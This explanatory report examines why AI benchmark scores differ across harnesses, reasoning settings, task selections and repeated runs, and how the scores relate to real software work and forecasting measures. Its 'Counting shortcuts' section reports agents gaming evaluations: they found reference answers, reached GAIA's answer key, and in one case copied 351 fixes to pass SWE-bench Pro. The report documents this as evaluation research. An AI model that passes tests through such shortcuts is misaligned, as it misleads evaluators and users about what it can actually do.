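| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

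Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. With reasoning off, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. The higher-scoring runs also cost less. Even so, the run that scored 99.9% cost about $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

The Standard score is better for comparing companies because every model gets the same simple interface. ARC Prize also believes a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter score better reflects what customers get, since OpenAI uses the same two settings in its own products. It is arguably also the fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

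The two settings also contain no advice about the games. ARC Prize had warned against harnesses that include such advice. Researchers at Duke University built one around a few public games, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

Some reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two harnesses. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this comparison. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%.

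That is still a large gain in a format very different from the grid puzzles, and it supports the view that models have become better at reasoning in general. ARC Prize designed the hidden games to be unlike the public ones, so practice on the public games should help less than it did with ARC-AGI-2. Practice could still have contributed, because ARC Prize released the first sample games in July 2025, which gave developers more than a year to train on similar ones. Its analysis of Astra covers how the model played, not how OpenAI trained it.

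OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3, citing the 99.9% score. Its launch page also quotes Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". He was referring to a run in the Provider Adapter harness in which Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline is the median number of actions among only the people who finished the level.

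ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, and as efficiently. It had said when launching ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not prove a system was AGI. The benchmark's games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

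## Why one model gets different scores on the same benchmark

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 98.6% in another, at the same reasoning effort. Testers on other benchmarks also choose the harness, its tools, the reasoning effort, the limits on each run, the number of attempts and the tasks to include. Each choice can change the same model's score.

### The harness

Brand and Denain collected three early examples from SWE-bench Verified. The examples date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the gaps show how much one model's score can vary on the same benchmark.

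| Model | Lower score | Higher score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 70.2%, custom harness | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o | 23%, SWE-Agent | 33.2%, Agentless | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33%, Epoch AI's harness | 57.6%, Agentless, reported by DeepSeek | 24.6 |

In their own runs, Brand and Denain found that some models often failed tasks because they didn't call the tools correctly. An agent that can't open a file will fail even if it understands the bug. Developers also train their models to work with particular tools, and that skill may not carry over to other tools.

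Epoch AI now gives every model editing tools in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's formats, because other developers often adopt these formats. Its February 2026 upgrade changed the harness, the environment and the token limits together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the higher scores. Epoch AI re-tested key models and dropped the older results from its default chart. Otherwise, a model tested in March might have looked better than one tested in January only because the setup had improved.

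More recent results show similar effects. In February 2026, Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Pro 1.0 (test)*, a page that collects published scores, listed two Claude models in two harnesses, apparently SWE-agent and the simpler mini-SWE-agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 50.5% in the first and 43.0% in the second, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.6% and 50.2%. Opus led by about 1 point in the first harness and about 7 in the second.

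Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 15.8% on MBABench 2.0 when it runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and at 7.9% when it runs in ChatGPT. The benchmark has 101 financial modelling tasks in spreadsheets, so these scores correspond to 16 and 8 tasks, which are small enough numbers that chance could explain part of the gap.

### Princeton's leaderboard

To separate the model's contribution from the harness's, a tester has to run several models in the same harnesses. Researchers led by Princeton University picked nine models and nine agent benchmarks, and found only two benchmarks on which anyone had tested four or more of the models in one harness.

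They built the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) to fill the gap. Its software runs agents on hundreds of virtual machines at once and records every model call and its cost. For their 2025 paper, they made 21,730 runs, each a single attempt at one task, on benchmarks of coding, web use, science and customer service, at a total cost of about $40,000. HAL has since reached 26,597 runs, but the group has stopped adding new models in order to concentrate on reliability, so its tables are of little use for comparing today's leading models.

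One study compared a general-purpose harness with harnesses specialised for each benchmark. The specialised harness scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small subset of SWE-bench Verified, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. The general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

Some models also work better in certain harnesses. On Online Mind2Web, a set of web tasks, Claude models did better in a harness called Browser-Use and OpenAI models did better in one called SeeAct. GPT-5 in SeeAct scored 42.3% at a cost of $171, and Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use scored 40.0% at a cost of $1,577. This ninefold difference in cost was reported as an effect of the harness, but the two runs also used different models.

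### Reasoning effort and limits

HAL found that more reasoning often didn't improve accuracy. It compared lower and higher reasoning settings for four models, and in 21 of 36 comparisons the higher setting gave the same or lower accuracy. The abstract says that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but this overstates the result because the 21 include ties.

A split of 21 to 15 is also roughly what chance would produce if the extra reasoning made little difference. For the Claude models, "high" meant a budget of only 4,096 tokens, so the experiment doesn't show what much longer reasoning would do. In later HAL results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the higher setting lowered the GAIA score from 74.5% to 70.9%, a difference of six questions, but raised the score on the SWE-bench Verified subset from 68.0% to 72.0%.

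In a 2026 comparison on Snorkel AI's leaderboard for a coding benchmark with 196 checkpoints, GPT-6 Astra in Codex passed 16.3% of the checkpoints at extra-high effort and 14.8% at medium. The higher setting passed three more checkpoints and cost nearly three times as much per checkpoint ($3.87 against $1.33). The two runs used different versions of Codex, so the difference in scores may not be due to effort alone. The difference was much larger on Gaia2, where GPT-5 scored 18.2% with minimal reasoning and 42.1% with high.

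Limits on steps or tokens affect scores only if agents reach them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 20 points on OSWorld when testers raised the limit from 15 steps to 100, but GPT-5.5 completed no more OSWorld 2.0 tasks with 500 steps than with 150. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI allows 2 million tokens per task, plus 20 million tokens of text that the model has already processed. Epoch AI has seen models reach these limits only when something had gone badly wrong, such as the model getting stuck in a loop.

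### Tasks left out

Epoch AI leaves out 16 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, which can change a score by at most 3.2 points. The exact effect depends on how a model's success rate on those 16 compares with its rate on the other 484:

change in score = (16/500) × (score on the 484 − score on the 16)

Epoch AI checked GPT-5 Mini's published results and found that leaving out the 16 tasks lowered its score only from 59.9% to 59.8%. The formula implies that the model solved about 10 of the 16, close to its usual rate.

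Leaving out a few tasks matters more when scores are close to 100%. Claude Opus 5 failed 15 of the 500 tasks in Vals AI's test, so it would score 100% if all 15 were among the excluded tasks.

### Whether a success repeats

A single run per task can't show whether an agent would solve the same task again. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that Agent S3 with GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times.

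Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied this with 15 models, using GAIA's 165 public questions and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeeded, the task's consistency is

(2*p* − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four of the five. The agent's outcome consistency is the average score over all tasks. The first version of the measure mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains and corrects this error.

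This measure rewards steady failure as much as steady success. A user is more likely to ask how often an agent that has succeeded once will succeed again. With five runs per task, the answer follows from the outcome consistency *C* and the accuracy *A*:

1 − 5(1 − *C*)/(16*A*)

The last column applies this formula to four of the agents on Princeton's GAIA page, *Benchmark*.

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Chance that a success repeats |
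|---|---|---|
| 79.2% | 0.84 | 94% |
| 62.8% | 0.60 | 80% |
| 34.4% | 0.58 | 62% |
| 12.9% | 0.84 | 61% |

The best and worst agents in the table are equally consistent, but the worst one is consistent mainly because it nearly always fails. Rabanser and colleagues found that two years of progress had brought only small gains in reliability, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. Smaller models could also be more consistent partly because they fail more consistently.

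Even the agent in the top row would fail about one time in 16 when repeating a task it had just solved, which matters if nobody checks its work.

The wording of a task also affects the score. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions as a hurried user might type them, with typos and abbreviations but the same meaning. On GAIA, the agent that scored 79.2% kept 88% of its accuracy, and another that scored 73.3% kept 96%. Both would then score about 70%, eliminating the first agent's 6-point lead. Some rewritten questions may have lost a detail that GAIA's strict grader required.

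### Counting shortcuts

Sometimes an agent passes a task without doing the work the task is supposed to test, for instance because it found the reference answer. The HAL researchers used a language model to search their logs for such cases and checked a sample by hand. They found eight runs on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, in which the agent had come across the answer.

Princeton researchers later audited their own general-purpose harness, found that agents could access GAIA's answers, and blocked that access. They also found and fixed a fault that had made agents fail every question with an Excel file. Princeton's 2025 GAIA scores in that harness, such as 64.85% for Claude Opus 4, probably predate both corrections, so they could be too high or too low.

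An evaluator can keep the grade from such a run, count the run as a failure, or block the shortcut and run the task again. This choice can change the score a great deal. The model that copied 351 fixes in Scale's SWE-bench Pro test lost about 16 points when Scale blocked the source and reran the tasks. Counting all 351 as failures would have lowered its score by 48 points.

Rerunning the task gives the best estimate of what the agent can do unaided. If that is too expensive, the evaluator can publish the score with and without the affected runs. Keeping the original grade makes sense only when a user would be equally happy with the result, as when an agent edits a spreadsheet with a script instead of the mouse. Using an answer key doesn't meet that standard, because real work rarely comes with one.

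### Developers' scores and independent scores

Developers know which settings suit their models and have a reason to use them, but the scores they report aren't always higher than those from other evaluators. Anthropic's score for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified was 4.5 points above Vals AI's, while its score for Claude Fable 5 on OSWorld was one point below the official result.

Independent testers also make mistakes, as Princeton's trouble with Excel files shows, and they can make a good model look weak by using a harness that doesn't suit it. Their main advantage is that they can apply the same rules to every model and have less to gain from the result. A developer can choose which benchmark, harness and run to publish, so its scores may be accurate but still flattering.

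### One standard harness or each model's best

The SWE-bench team publishes one table for SWE-bench Verified that ranks complete systems, whatever their harness, and another, called "Bash Only", that compares models all run in mini-SWE-agent. CAIS likewise tests all models on SWE-bench Pro in Terminus-2, a harness with only a command line, to keep the comparison fair.

Testing models in a standard harness shows which does better under the same conditions, but those conditions can favour one model, as happened with two Claude models on CORE-Bench Hard. CORE-Agent is a harness built for that benchmark, and Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent.

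| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |

Opus 4.5 scored 9 points below its predecessor in CORE-Agent but 36 points above it in Claude Code. Each score is based on 45 tasks, so the first gap is only four tasks and could be chance, while the second is 16 tasks. Someone who saw only the CORE-Agent results would have concluded that Opus 4.5 was no better at this work.

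Testing each model in its best harness measures what people can get the model to do. This is more relevant to customers and to anyone worried about misuse, because a low score in a plain harness doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. But the score also reflects how much work went into the harness and, in the leading GAIA systems, the use of several models together. A better harness may also soon make the score out of date.

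Epoch AI reports results from its own simple harness and from Claude Code and Codex, so readers can answer both questions. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that a benchmark is still useful after its scores have saturated, for studying how much the model matters relative to the harness.

### What a score must state

The two CORE-Bench Hard scores for Claude Opus 4.5 show what readers need to know before comparing results. The details come from three Princeton University pages, *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, *Claude Code* and *CORE-Bench Hard*, and from *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by Princeton's Sayash Kapoor. "Not listed" means the result pages for the model and harness don't give the information.

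| A score should state | The 42.2% score | The 77.8% score |
|---|---|---|
| Model and reasoning effort | Claude Opus 4.5, effort not listed | Claude Opus 4.5, effort not listed |
| Harness and version | CORE-Agent, version not listed | Claude Code, version not listed |
| Limits on steps, tokens and time | Not listed | Not listed |
| Attempts per task | Not listed | Not listed |
| Tasks included | 45, judging by the percentages | 45, judging by the percentages |
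| Grading | Automatic | Automatic; 95.5% after manual corrections |
| How it counts shortcuts | Not listed | Not listed |
| Who ran the test | Princeton | Submitted by Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, and checked by Princeton |
| Cost, without discounts for reused text | $168.99 | $87.16 |

About 36 points of the rise from 42.2% to 95.5% came with the change to Claude Code, and about 18 came from correcting the grader's mistakes. The 36 points are purely a harness effect only if the reasoning effort, limits and number of attempts were the same in both runs.

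## What high scores have meant for real software work

Top scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33% to 97% in about two years. If agents became correspondingly more useful, maintainers should accept their code, users should get everything they asked for, and developers who use agents should produce more software. Researchers have looked for each of these effects.

### Would maintainers accept the patches?

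METR (2026) asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and most had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, in a copy of the project from the time of the bug, and either accepted it or requested changes. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

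The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches. They accepted only 68%, although the projects had originally merged all 47. METR treats this as a measure of how much reviewers' judgements vary, and divides every acceptance rate by 0.68 to correct for it. If the maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its corrected rate is 50%.

After the correction, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Without the correction, the gap was 35 points. The size of the correction is uncertain because it is based on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't account for this uncertainty.

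Some patches failed to fix the reported problem or broke other code, as other audits also found. Maintainers objected to the code quality of others, for example because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Claude models. Claude Opus 4 got barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were less serious because the code worked and fell short only on quality.

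A score of 60% doesn't mean that an agent can resolve 60% of a project's issues without help. But models with higher scores did produce acceptable code more often. Acceptance rose considerably from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example. METR estimates that acceptance grew about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but calls this weak evidence. When it counted only models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

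METR also estimated how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers. Neither number is precise, because most of the benchmark's tasks are short and similar in length.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable patches, and it expects better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. The study also can't show how many patches maintainers would accept from the 2026 models that score above 90%.

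### Grading code as a maintainer would

FrontierCode, released in June 2026, includes maintainers' standards in its grading. Its publisher, Cognition, sells the coding agent Devin and so has a commercial interest in how people judge such agents. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

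For each task, the maintainer lists blockers, which are faults that would stop them from merging a solution, and other criteria that affect only the score. Besides running ordinary tests, the grader checks whether the agent changed more files than necessary. It also runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail if they detect the problem. One language model judges the quality of the code, and another adapts the tests to the names the agent chose, so that a sound solution doesn't fail just because a function has a different name.

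One task required the agent to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of longer warnings but printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. Users would see the same text, but if a developer later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each longer warning would go there. The maintainer had made using the function for every warning a blocker, so the solution scored zero. In an ordinary review, a maintainer might have asked for a small change and then merged it.

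Opus 4.8, which scored 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified, had the best FrontierCode results at launch: 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 51.8% on all 150. These results imply that it scored about 87% on the 50 easiest, assuming the same reasoning setting was best for each group. A solution that maintainers would merge can still lose points for style, so the share of mergeable solutions is at least as high as the score and probably higher.

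In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks with 43% more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Kimi K3 17.7%. Astra and Kimi K3 had been less than a point apart on the repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. Models with nearly equal scores on a saturated benchmark can therefore differ widely in how well they handle brief instructions and a project's unwritten rules.

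These results cover newer models than METR's and support its finding that passing tests is a lower standard than writing acceptable code. They are weaker evidence of what maintainers would decide, because the maintainers wrote the criteria but don't review each solution. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't check whether the blockers are reasonable. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page rates the benchmark "Not enough info".

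### Most of the request, or all of it

Code that a maintainer would accept is still of limited use if it does only part of what the user wanted. Researchers from Alibaba and several Asian universities released Co-Design Bench in October 2026 to test for this problem. According to Arab48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026), they began with 37,463 distinct requests from 26,314 real coding sessions and looked for signs of trouble, such as a user who rephrased a request several times or undid the agent's changes by hand. Experts then selected 273 tasks and wrote 2,331 hidden acceptance criteria, an average of about 8.5 per task.

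In each task, the agent must change an existing application. Automatic evaluators inspect the code and test the application in a browser. A second evaluator then challenges favourable verdicts to catch features that only look finished. Menow's *Créer une application avec l’IA* describes faults that can make a result incomplete, such as a price that changes in a table but not in the total.

GPT-6 Astra came first among ten models. It met 69.9% of a task's criteria on average but met all of them in only 26.4% of tasks. On the tasks it didn't complete, it met about 59% of the criteria. It completed 41% of the tasks that involved a local change, which often gave instructions in an image, recording or document, and 17.9% of the tasks that required coordinated changes across a whole repository.

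Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 rank in the same order here as on SWE-bench Verified. They completed 18.3%, 14.3% and 10.3% of the tasks, far below their scores on the older benchmark. Three models are weak evidence, but the matching order suggests that SWE-bench Verified can help rank models even when its percentages are a poor guide to performance on other coding work.

The researchers chose requests that had been difficult for earlier agents, so the 26.4% is not a success rate for everyday use. The agent also gets one fixed request, and no user points out what is missing. Menow notes that the automatic evaluators also have limits.

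Other recent benchmarks show a similar gap between partial and complete success. *GameASG-Bench* (2026) covers developing small games. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) describes tasks whose requirements change along the way. SWE-CoWork puts the agent in a simulated software company where requirements are scattered among 26 colleagues and sometimes conflict (Faisal, 2026, *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*). The table shows GPT-6 Astra's results on all four.

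| Benchmark | Tasks | Average partial result | Tasks completed in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Design Bench | 273 | 69.9% of acceptance criteria | 26.4% |
| GameASG-Bench | 47 | 93.2% of second-level checks | 55.3% |
| Evolving requirements | 61 | 82.2% of requirement groups | 59.0% to 72.1%, depending on the measure |
| SWE-CoWork | 101 | About 63% of fail-to-pass tests | Under 8% |

The model with the highest partial score doesn't always finish the most tasks. On tasks with evolving requirements, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash met 86.5% of the requirement groups, a higher share than Astra, but by the strictest measure it completed 26 tasks and Astra completed 36.

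Real users also keep adding to their requests. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) turns recorded sessions into test tasks, and 87.6% of those tasks draw on at least one message after the first. Where the work took several sessions, users substantively added or changed requirements in 33 of the 40 later sessions. A benchmark with one complete, fixed request is therefore easier than real work because it gives requirements at the start that a user might mention only later, but it is also harder because no user is there to notice a missing feature and ask for it.

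### Does AI save developers time?

METR's randomised trials measured people working with AI tools. In the first, in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

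The best models of the time could resolve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks by themselves, so the slowdown surprised METR and other experts. METR suggests that its maintainer study makes the result slightly less surprising, because developers may still have to correct a patch that passes the tests. Benchmark scores also don't count the time developers spend writing instructions, waiting for the agent and reading its code.

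METR published results from a second trial in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out AI having no effect.

METR considered the new estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. If those were the tasks where AI helps most, the trial understates how much time AI saves.

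The first trial is the best evidence here that a rising benchmark score didn't guarantee faster work, because it used random assignment. But it covers only a small group of experts working in familiar code with tools that are now old. It also can't show which part of the score was misleading. An agent might really fix half of all small bugs and still slow down an expert who could have fixed them quickly.

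### More code, but fewer extra releases

Field studies count what developers produce in their ordinary work. In a July 2026 study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found that the number of pull requests rose to 2.09 times its baseline. The share that developers later reverted (undid) stayed flat. The share that reviewers merged also stayed flat, so the number of merged pull requests must have roughly doubled too.

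This is more encouraging than METR's maintainer study, but the two don't conflict. METR tested patches that agents wrote alone in one attempt, while a developer at work can correct or discard an agent's code before anyone else sees it. Reviewers at work also make real decisions about code their project will have to keep.

Quality may have fallen even though the merge rate stayed flat. Reviewers with twice as many pull requests may check each one less carefully, and developers usually revert only changes that cause noticeable trouble. Developers may also be splitting their work into smaller pieces, which would make the count overstate the growth in output. The study measures output rather than benchmark performance, so it can't show whether a model that scores ten points higher makes its users more productive.

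In work that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. If both increases applied to the same developers, each release would now involve more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8/1.3).

Some of the extra activity may be wasted, but it could also go into testing, maintenance or larger releases. Downloads are an even less direct measure because they depend on whether people want the software and hear about it, and a new version can be much better without attracting new users. The study is strong evidence against treating growth in code as growth in useful software, but weak evidence about whether SWE-bench correctly measures an agent's ability to fix bugs.

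### A component of the work

Defenders of coding benchmarks can reply that nobody designed them to predict releases or downloads. The benchmarks cover only one part of software work. People must also decide what to build, review the changes and coordinate with colleagues before software reaches users, so faster coding may just move the delay to those steps.

If writing code takes up 30% of the time needed to produce a release, and an agent makes that part ten times faster, the release still takes 73% of the original time (70% for everything else and 3% for coding). The team could then produce about 37% more releases. Even if a benchmark measured coding perfectly, a huge improvement in coding would therefore bring only a modest increase in releases.

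Records of real sessions support this reply. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) draws on 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used agents in JetBrains programming tools. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks but well under half of the messages in sessions with at least three messages. In the other messages, engineers asked the agent to explain code, plan, review, reorganise code or run something. Those longer sessions were a third of the sample, and shorter ones may look more like benchmark tasks.

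OpenAI also points out that developers wrote the issues and pull requests behind the tasks to work with each other, often over long discussions, not as self-contained tests. A benchmark that isolates one change from that discussion leaves out some of the work by design.

The reply explains the gap between coding activity and releases well, because review, demand and organisation all come between them, but it explains METR's maintainer study less well. SWE-bench is supposed to measure whether a patch fixes the reported bug without breaking other code, and maintainers found patches that passed the tests but failed to do this. Objections to style and design are harder to classify. A benchmark can reasonably leave them out, but then its score measures only whether the code works, and people who have to maintain that code for years will ask for more.

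## How forecasters and institutes use the scores

Forecasters need a measure that keeps rising as AI agents improve to predict what agents will be able to do in two years. Benchmark percentages stop at 100, and the top scores on SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld and ARC-AGI-2 are already above 90. Epoch AI and METR have each built a measure that can keep tracking progress after scores on a single benchmark reach their limit. Forecasters use both measures as well as the raw percentages, and enough of their predictions have reached their target dates to compare with the results.

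### Why a percentage makes a poor trend line

Models with very different abilities can get the same score when that score is near 0% or 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. The effective minimum can also be above 0%, since guessing earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and the maximum can be below 100%, since even a perfect model can fail faulty tasks.

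The significance of a ten-point rise also depends on the starting score. An agent that goes from 45% to 55% fails about a fifth fewer tasks, while one that goes from 85% to 95% fails two-thirds fewer. Statisticians often compare such changes in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the score. The first rise is 0.40 in log-odds and the second is 1.21, three times as much. A straight line through the percentages treats the two rises as equal and eventually passes 100%.

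A forecaster who converts scores to log-odds still has to estimate how difficult each benchmark is before comparing them. A score of 50% on an easy benchmark shows less capability than 50% on a hard one.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models and benchmarks on one scale. It borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score it expects a model to get on a benchmark:

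expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch AI's example uses ARC-AGI, probably the first version, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty (*D*) of 145.4, but their slopes (*α*) differ. For a model with a capability (*C*) of 150, *α*(*C* − *D*) on ARC-AGI is 0.21 × 4.6, or 0.966, which gives an expected score of 72%.

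| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score, model with capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score, model with capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

In practice, the scores are known and the capabilities aren't, so the calculation runs the other way:

*C* = *D* + ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/*α*

Suppose one model has been tested only on WeirdML and scored 39%, and another has been tested only on ARC-AGI and scored 72%. The formula gives the first a capability of 145.4 − 0.447/0.08, or 139.8, and the second a capability of 145.4 + 0.944/0.21, or 149.9. They are about 10 points apart, even though they were never tested on the same benchmark.

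This works only if the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes are right. Epoch AI estimates them together with the models' capabilities, using models scored on several benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The scores determine only how far apart models and benchmarks are, so the scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

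The main benefit is a long series. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by a steady 0.55 units a year on their original scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. That is about 13 to 16 ECI points a year, judging by the two models that fix today's scale. They also found signs that the pace of progress nearly doubled in spring 2024. However, in simulated data with no speed-up, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, so they recommend using it only alongside other evidence.

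The index describes a model's ability with a single number, which works badly for some benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher there than the formula predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on coding and Google on images.

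Faults in the benchmarks also distort the ECI. If a tenth of the tasks in a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope were impossible, a perfect model would score 90%, and that score alone would place it only about 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Developers can also train their models for the benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that the index then overestimates those models. To limit the effect of developers publishing only their best results, Epoch AI adds scores from its own test runs and from independent leaderboards.

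An index's values also depend on which benchmarks it includes. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a LessWrong post, describes an alternative to Epoch AI's index that uses a larger set of benchmarks but drops eight that are easy for people. The alternative also rates each reasoning setting separately and includes human baselines. These choices make its values differ from Epoch AI's.

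### METR's time horizon

METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The curve can be written as

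chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same S-shaped curve as Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty.

For an invented agent with a horizon of two hours and *β* = 1, the curve gives these values:

| Human time for the task | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
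|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's chance of success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, here two hours. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%, here 30 minutes. With a steeper curve (*β* = 2), the 80% horizon would be one hour.

Hours of skilled work are easier to picture than ECI points, but people often misread them. The hours measure how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks as a group, but its success rate can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original measurements. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved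 the rest.

The times also describe people who are new to the work, such as freelancers, and an expert who already knew the project would often be faster. METR's tasks are mostly about software, with clear instructions and automatic grading. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a day's work in an ordinary job.

The two measures agree fairly well. In Ho and colleagues' data, a model's capability estimate explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon, while single benchmarks explained a median of 62%. Predictions based on SWE-bench Verified alone were worse than guessing the average. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

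### How the choice of tasks changes the trend

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how the group enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also revised 53 tasks. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes on both versions. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, so its current values differ somewhat from those shown.

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | 95% confidence interval, new tasks |
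|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
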